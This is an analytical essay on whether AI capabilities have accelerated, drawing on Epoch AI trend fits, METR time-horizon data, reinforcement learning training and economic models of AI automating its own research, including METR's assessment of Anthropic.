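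A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as one that can't, so Epoch AI used a score that penalises the extra flexibility. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, where lower is better. The evidence therefore favours the bend by a factor of

$$e^{(48.8-43.6)/2} \approx 13.5$$

A stricter penalty reduces the factor to 5.7. This is fairly good evidence from only 17 data points, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. It did not test whether a smooth curve would fit the ECI better than a bend.

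Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend in AI capabilities. One was a straight line, and another was a line with at most one bend. Five were curves that get steadily steeper, including a hyperbola that, like population in Kremer's model, reaches infinity at a definite date. The last was a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

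The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. A shape that fits past data closely but predicts later data badly scores poorly on this test. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

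Progress sped up on the first three measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across them. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

When Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data from September 2026, reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier non-reasoning models. On this scale, AI progress sped up once and then stayed at the faster rate for nearly two years, which resembles Hanson's separate phases of economic growth more than hyperbolic growth.

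Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### From imitation to trial and error

The most likely explanation is a change in how models are trained. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. This teaches it a great deal, but people mostly publish finished work and leave out their false starts. Training on correct programs, for example, gives a model little practice at debugging its own.

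Reinforcement learning provides that practice. A developer gives the model a programming problem and lets it try many times, and training favours the attempts that pass automated tests. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers and for proofs that a computer can check. The model now learns from its own attempts, and their supply depends on computing power and the number of suitable tasks rather than on how much people have written.

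This resembles the removal of a bottleneck. Developers already had capable models and plenty of computing power, which were an unused stock in the terms of the overhang argument, and a new source of feedback let them get much more out of both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without extra research effort. In the idea-production equation, that would be a rise in $\delta$, the productivity of research, with the number of researchers unchanged.

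However, the bottleneck was more likely the limits of what models could learn from text than a shortage of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Epoch AI recorded 18 trillion tokens of training text for Qwen2.5, a leading open model released that September. Developers had therefore used only a small part of the stock when progress sped up.

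Human culture never had a fixed stock of material to learn from, because people who learned from others also added to what was known. A larger population therefore produced more to learn as well as more learners. A model that only imitates old text adds nothing for the next model. With reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successful attempts, which is closer to how a toolmaker improves an inherited design. A checking program serves as the ratchet by picking out the attempts worth keeping. An archer could see whether a new arrow flew further, but a model can learn this way only on tasks for which somebody has written a checker.

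### Did progress speed up too early?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. The 90 percent range for the date ends on 19 August, also before that release. This seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

The method may have put the bend too early, though. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fitted trend could not jump. In the later analysis with separate lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the others in September 2024 and then improved nearly 8 points a year faster. Extended backward, those two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. Requiring the lines to meet could therefore make a jump in September look like a bend in the spring.

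Other evidence suggests that something did change in early 2024. The best score for a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next 12 months. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, so the small first gain may be partly an error, but the 11-point rise is harder to explain that way. In METR's original estimates, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, also had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, though the ranges for the two overlap heavily.

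Developers may have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length. They may also have got better at choosing training text, but they publish little about either change. The training-regime explanation fits the timing only if the new regime began gradually, some months before outsiders could see it.

### Longer thinking and more computing power

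Reasoning models differ from earlier ones in two ways at once, because they have had more reinforcement learning and they spend longer on each answer. Some developers have released both kinds of model built on the same base, which gives a rough idea of how much the combination is worth on the ECI:

| Without long reasoning | ECI | With long reasoning | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
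| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The gains from longer thinking are close to the 4.7-point jump between the two trend lines, so longer thinking could explain most of the jump. But a one-off gain would not make later models improve faster. That would require each new model to gain more from thinking than the last.

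Models have gained to some extent from using more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra computing power this way, led the standard versions by 0.3 points with GPT-5 and by 3.0 with GPT-5.5. But the standard versions also gained 8.7 points in the eight and a half months between those two models, or about 12 a year. The standard versions may think for longer than they used to, so the effects of thinking time and reinforcement learning are hard to separate completely. The two may work together, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of extra thinking time.

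More computing power in training is a weaker explanation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took only about 18 percent more than DeepSeek-V3, yet it gained about as much as non-reasoning models had been gaining in a year. The longer record points the same way:

| Period | Increase in training computing power | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | About 11,000 times | About 130 times |
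| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2023–2025) | About 3 times | About 26 times |

The estimates for individual models are rough, and GPT-5 could have used as much as ten times the computing power of GPT-4. Even so, computing power grew far less in the second period than in the first, while the time horizon grew much more per doubling of computing power. Developers still need computing power, including for reinforcement learning, but they must have found a better way to use it.

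### Changes in the tests

An apparent acceleration could also come from the way researchers measure progress. METR has revised its set of tasks more than once, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shows how much difference this can make. The revision of January 2026 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. Doubling times changed as follows:

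| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. The new tasks explain part of the measured speed, but progress since 2024 was much faster than the long-run average on both the old and new tasks. The 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report is about 110 days, slightly slower than the January figure. They used harder tasks, so the difference is only weak evidence of a slowdown, but it does not suggest further acceleration.

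Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for people who failed a task and for times that METR had only estimated. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. For example, an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

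The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years. This unevenness can't explain why time horizons have kept doubling so quickly at lengths of many hours.

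Developers may also have aimed their training at the benchmarks. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which AI companies have explicitly worked to improve. Some of the gain on any one test may come from narrow practice. But OpenAI's model also made progress on hundreds of mathematics problems that nobody had solved, so the company couldn't have trained it on the answers. Training aimed at mathematics has evidently improved models' mathematical ability beyond the tests.

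### Work that is hard to check

It is harder to tell how far the gains extend beyond such subjects. WeirdML V2 is a useful case because its problems involve programming, so a general speed-up ought to appear there, but models improved on it at a steady rate. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those limits. If so, the speed-up depends on how closely a task resembles those practised in training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a modest acceleration.

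METR's November update included some tasks that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved. On test design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Two ratings on such a scale are not enough to show whether progress has accelerated.

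Agents also do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers gave to agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. That puts the 50 percent horizon for this research at around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of what METR found for the best public models on checkable tasks.

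The gap is wider under the stricter standard that agents complete tasks 80 percent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks put the length of such tasks at 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

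These ratios probably overstate the difference in ability, because some real assignments are badly specified or impossible to complete. If one in five were, even a perfect worker could not succeed on more than 80 percent. Performance on real assignments could also be lower and still grow just as fast. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but that comparison covers only June to October. It gives some reason to doubt that the acceleration was equally strong everywhere, though a longer record would be much stronger evidence.

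### Running out of text and of easy gains

Forecasters expected each training regime to reach a limit. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they raised their estimate of the stock and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Extrapolating from past growth gives a similar date. GPT-2 was trained on about 11 billion tokens in 2019 and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion in 2024, so the amount doubled about every five and a half months. Four more doublings would have used up the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens by the middle of 2026.

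The leading developers rarely publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether they have reached the limit. Progress on the ECI has not slowed as it would have if models still depended on text alone. But this doesn't show that training models to imitate text would have kept working. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which scored 5 points less than o1 had two months earlier. After that, no company set a record with a non-reasoning model.

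The argument that gains from reinforcement learning would soon fade is based on how much computing power it needs. Suppose a developer starts by using 1 percent as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for learning from text. Raising that to 10 percent increases the total by only 9 percent. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning took about 10 percent as much computing power as learning from text for OpenAI's o3, and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. By 2026, developers should therefore have nearly run out of tenfold increases that add little to the total, and some forecasters expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months.

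Early results gave the sceptics some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was little more than two hours at the time. Large increases in reinforcement learning had sped up progress without producing a very large jump.

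Forecasts made a few months later were too low. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. In November, METR used harder tasks and confirmed that horizons had passed 24 hours, more than a month before the end of the year.

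The expected fade had therefore not appeared in time horizons by November 2026. The ECI data are slightly less clear, because no model beat Claude Fable 5's June score before the data ended on 1 September, but an earlier record had stood for longer in early 2025. A fade could also be under way without showing in either measure. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. That extra research could make up for shrinking returns from reinforcement learning.

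## AI systems as a growing population of researchers

In Kremer's model of human history, better technology fed more people, and more people improved the technology. The closest match in AI is models doing the research that leads to their successors. The same chips can run more copies of a more efficient successor, and each copy of a more capable one gets more done. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the copies could work in parallel and around the clock as long as there is computing power to run them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that the effective workforce of each leading American developer would soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

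A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, though, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

### When progress feeds on itself

The idea-production equation, $dA/dt = \delta N^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$, can also describe an AI developer. $N$ is then the number of researchers and $A$ is the quality of the software, meaning how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training a model to the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. The requirement therefore halved about every nine months.

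If the number of researchers grows steadily, software ends up improving $r$ times as fast, where

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

An $r$ of 1.5 means that each doubling of the research staff eventually doubles the quality of the software one and a half times. With human researchers, the developer has to hire the extra staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can fully replace them and the supply of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many researchers, so $N$ rises in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate of software becomes

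$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

The exponent is positive when $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the number of researchers makes software 2.8 times as good, which is enough to run 2.8 times as many researchers, more than the original doubling. If $r$ is 0.5, the same doubling makes software only 1.4 times as good, and each further round adds less.

The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if $\phi$ were 0.5 and the first doubling took a year:

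| $r$ | $\lambda$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 6 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |

If $r$ is 1.5, the equation predicts that software will become infinitely good after about 6.3 years. That is as absurd as the infinite population that von Foerster predicted, so some limit would have to intervene first. If $r$ is 0.5, progress never stops but keeps slowing.

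Software progress can still speed up temporarily when $r$ is below 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 and a developer suddenly gets ten times as many researchers, software improves about 1.8 times as fast. The rate then declines, reaching its old level once the software is ten times better.

Full automation of research is not enough for progress to keep speeding up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it would not necessarily do so if ideas get harder to find or research runs short of something AI cannot supply.

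### Estimates of the return

Nobody has measured $r$ well for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) both estimated from past progress that $\phi$ is below 1 for software, so progress would gradually slow if the human staff stayed the same size. Once AI does some of the research, the outcome depends on whether $r$ exceeds 1, which is less clear. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as imperfect and mixed, and say $r$ could be above 1.

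Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research at present, while AI does only part of the work. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15 percent would make it about four times as productive.

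Dividing 9 by 15 gives a rough present-day equivalent of $r$, about 0.6. The figure is very uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. It is likely to rise as AI takes over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it has been rising. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

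They also warn that the feedback could be strong in a narrow field. AI might get steadily better at making AI software more efficient without improving as quickly at most other work. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and let a team from METR examine its research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

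Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of how fast the software was improving and details of possible bottlenecks.

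METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
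| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier period began around the 2024 trend break, so Anthropic seems to have sped up from a pace that was already fast. But METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

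Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models, which Mowshowitz notes raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in ability rather than faster progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Its reasons for crediting AI are mostly in the redacted material, so outsiders are less able to check this part of the assessment than any other.

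Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This fairly close agreement makes a simple error by METR less likely, but both estimates draw on Anthropic's data.

### What faster coding does for research

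Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code and not their value. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure might imply for research as a whole.

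The answer depends on whether coding and the rest of a researcher's work are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of the other. Left and right shoes are complements, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI, and AI now makes them $g$ times as fast at it, their total output rises by a factor of

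$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, is 3, output rises to 5.7 times its original level, but if $\sigma$ is 0.5, it rises to only 2.2 times that level because thinking and planning limit it.

Anthropic's figure measures how much code people produced, which also depends on how they divide their time. Kwa found that this makes the answer much less sensitive to $\sigma$:

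| $\sigma$ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (substitutes) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers with faster coding tools spend more of their time on the other work, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

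The calculation treats all the extra code as useful, but AI may write longer programs for the same job. After roughly adjusting for this and for AI helping less with important code, Kwa gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, perhaps partly for fun. Kwa's best guess is a gain of 2.5 times, but some METR colleagues put more weight on these problems.

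A more direct approach is to give people different models and compare how fast they work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the study was a pilot with one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

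### Can more researchers replace computing power?

Even researchers who work much faster need to test their ideas, and tests of AI software use a lot of computing power. In a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa cites, the pace of research is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}$$

Making researchers 2.83 times as productive then speeds up research by only 1.77 times, and doubling its pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

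Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling at Anthropic implies an even larger gain in labour. A model's ability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it, so if software is responsible for the speed-up, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving software that quickly takes four to nine times as much labour if labour and experiments matter equally. Because faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, Cotra puts the necessary gain in labour at around ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

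Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure well. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because programmers in an earlier METR study that Kwa describes thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 percent. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely for an earlier model. If the true gain is closer to Kwa's 2.5 times, something besides AI must explain much of the acceleration.

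In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that the missing factor is computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for experimental computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, not for experiments, so the two claims do not directly conflict. They also differ partly over what should count as AI's contribution, because without AI the extra experiments would have been less worth paying for.

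Computing power matters even more for whether an acceleration can continue. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extra AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips if labour and computing power are substitutes ($\sigma > 1$) and $r$ is above 1. If they are complements ($\sigma < 1$), experiments eventually limit progress however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if $\phi$ were above 1, in which case a fixed human staff could also accelerate progress without limit, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ must be high enough to offset labour's limited share of the work. For a share of 0.55, $r$ would need to be above about 1.8.

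To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This looks like substitution, with a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that when computing power became 1 percent cheaper relative to pay, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee.

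But the leading models were growing, so a full-scale experiment took more computing power every year. The price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies kept running them. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

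The data are too limited to show whether computing power and research labour are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their figures for research computing power were mostly guesswork. They took a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one unit for research to three for training, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, so the estimate that supports complements is especially weak. The estimate that supports substitutes is also questionable, because it should not have changed so much when they accounted for model size.

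How much computing power limits AI researchers depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage of this kind would not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model. But AI researchers could loosen it if they kept getting better at choosing and interpreting small tests, since they would be replacing computing power with thought.

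Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that experiments are already holding progress back. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a bottleneck that is harmless when researchers are ten times as productive could matter when they are a hundred times as productive.

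### Chips in place of food

Chips, and the money to buy and power them, limit how many AI systems can do research, much as food limited the number of human inventors. Better software raises this limit, as better farming raised the limit on human inventors.

The number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the human population. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and each new person needed many years of care and teaching. A developer can copy a trained model in seconds, so the number of AI researchers can rise almost as soon as there is capacity to run more. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. If the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability also fell as fast as the amount needed to train one has, the number of copies could rise nearly eightfold a year. The actual increase in AI researchers would be smaller,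 because developers also use chips for experiments, training larger models and serving paying customers. Identical copies also add less variety than the same number of distinct researchers would.

Farmers could grow more food themselves, but AI systems doing research cannot yet make their own chips. Instead, more capable models earn more money, which pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and warn that shortages of electricity or capital could weaken it. In human history, the feedback between population and technology broke when richer people began to have fewer children. The AI loop would weaken if better models stopped earning enough to pay for more chips, or if governments or companies chose to limit the growth.

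AI researchers can become faster as well as more numerous, which no human population could do. Ten people working side by side duplicate some of one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Cotra compares the gain at Anthropic to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which avoids most of this duplication and waiting. But an experiment that occupies the available chips for a week still takes a week, no matter how quickly the researchers think.
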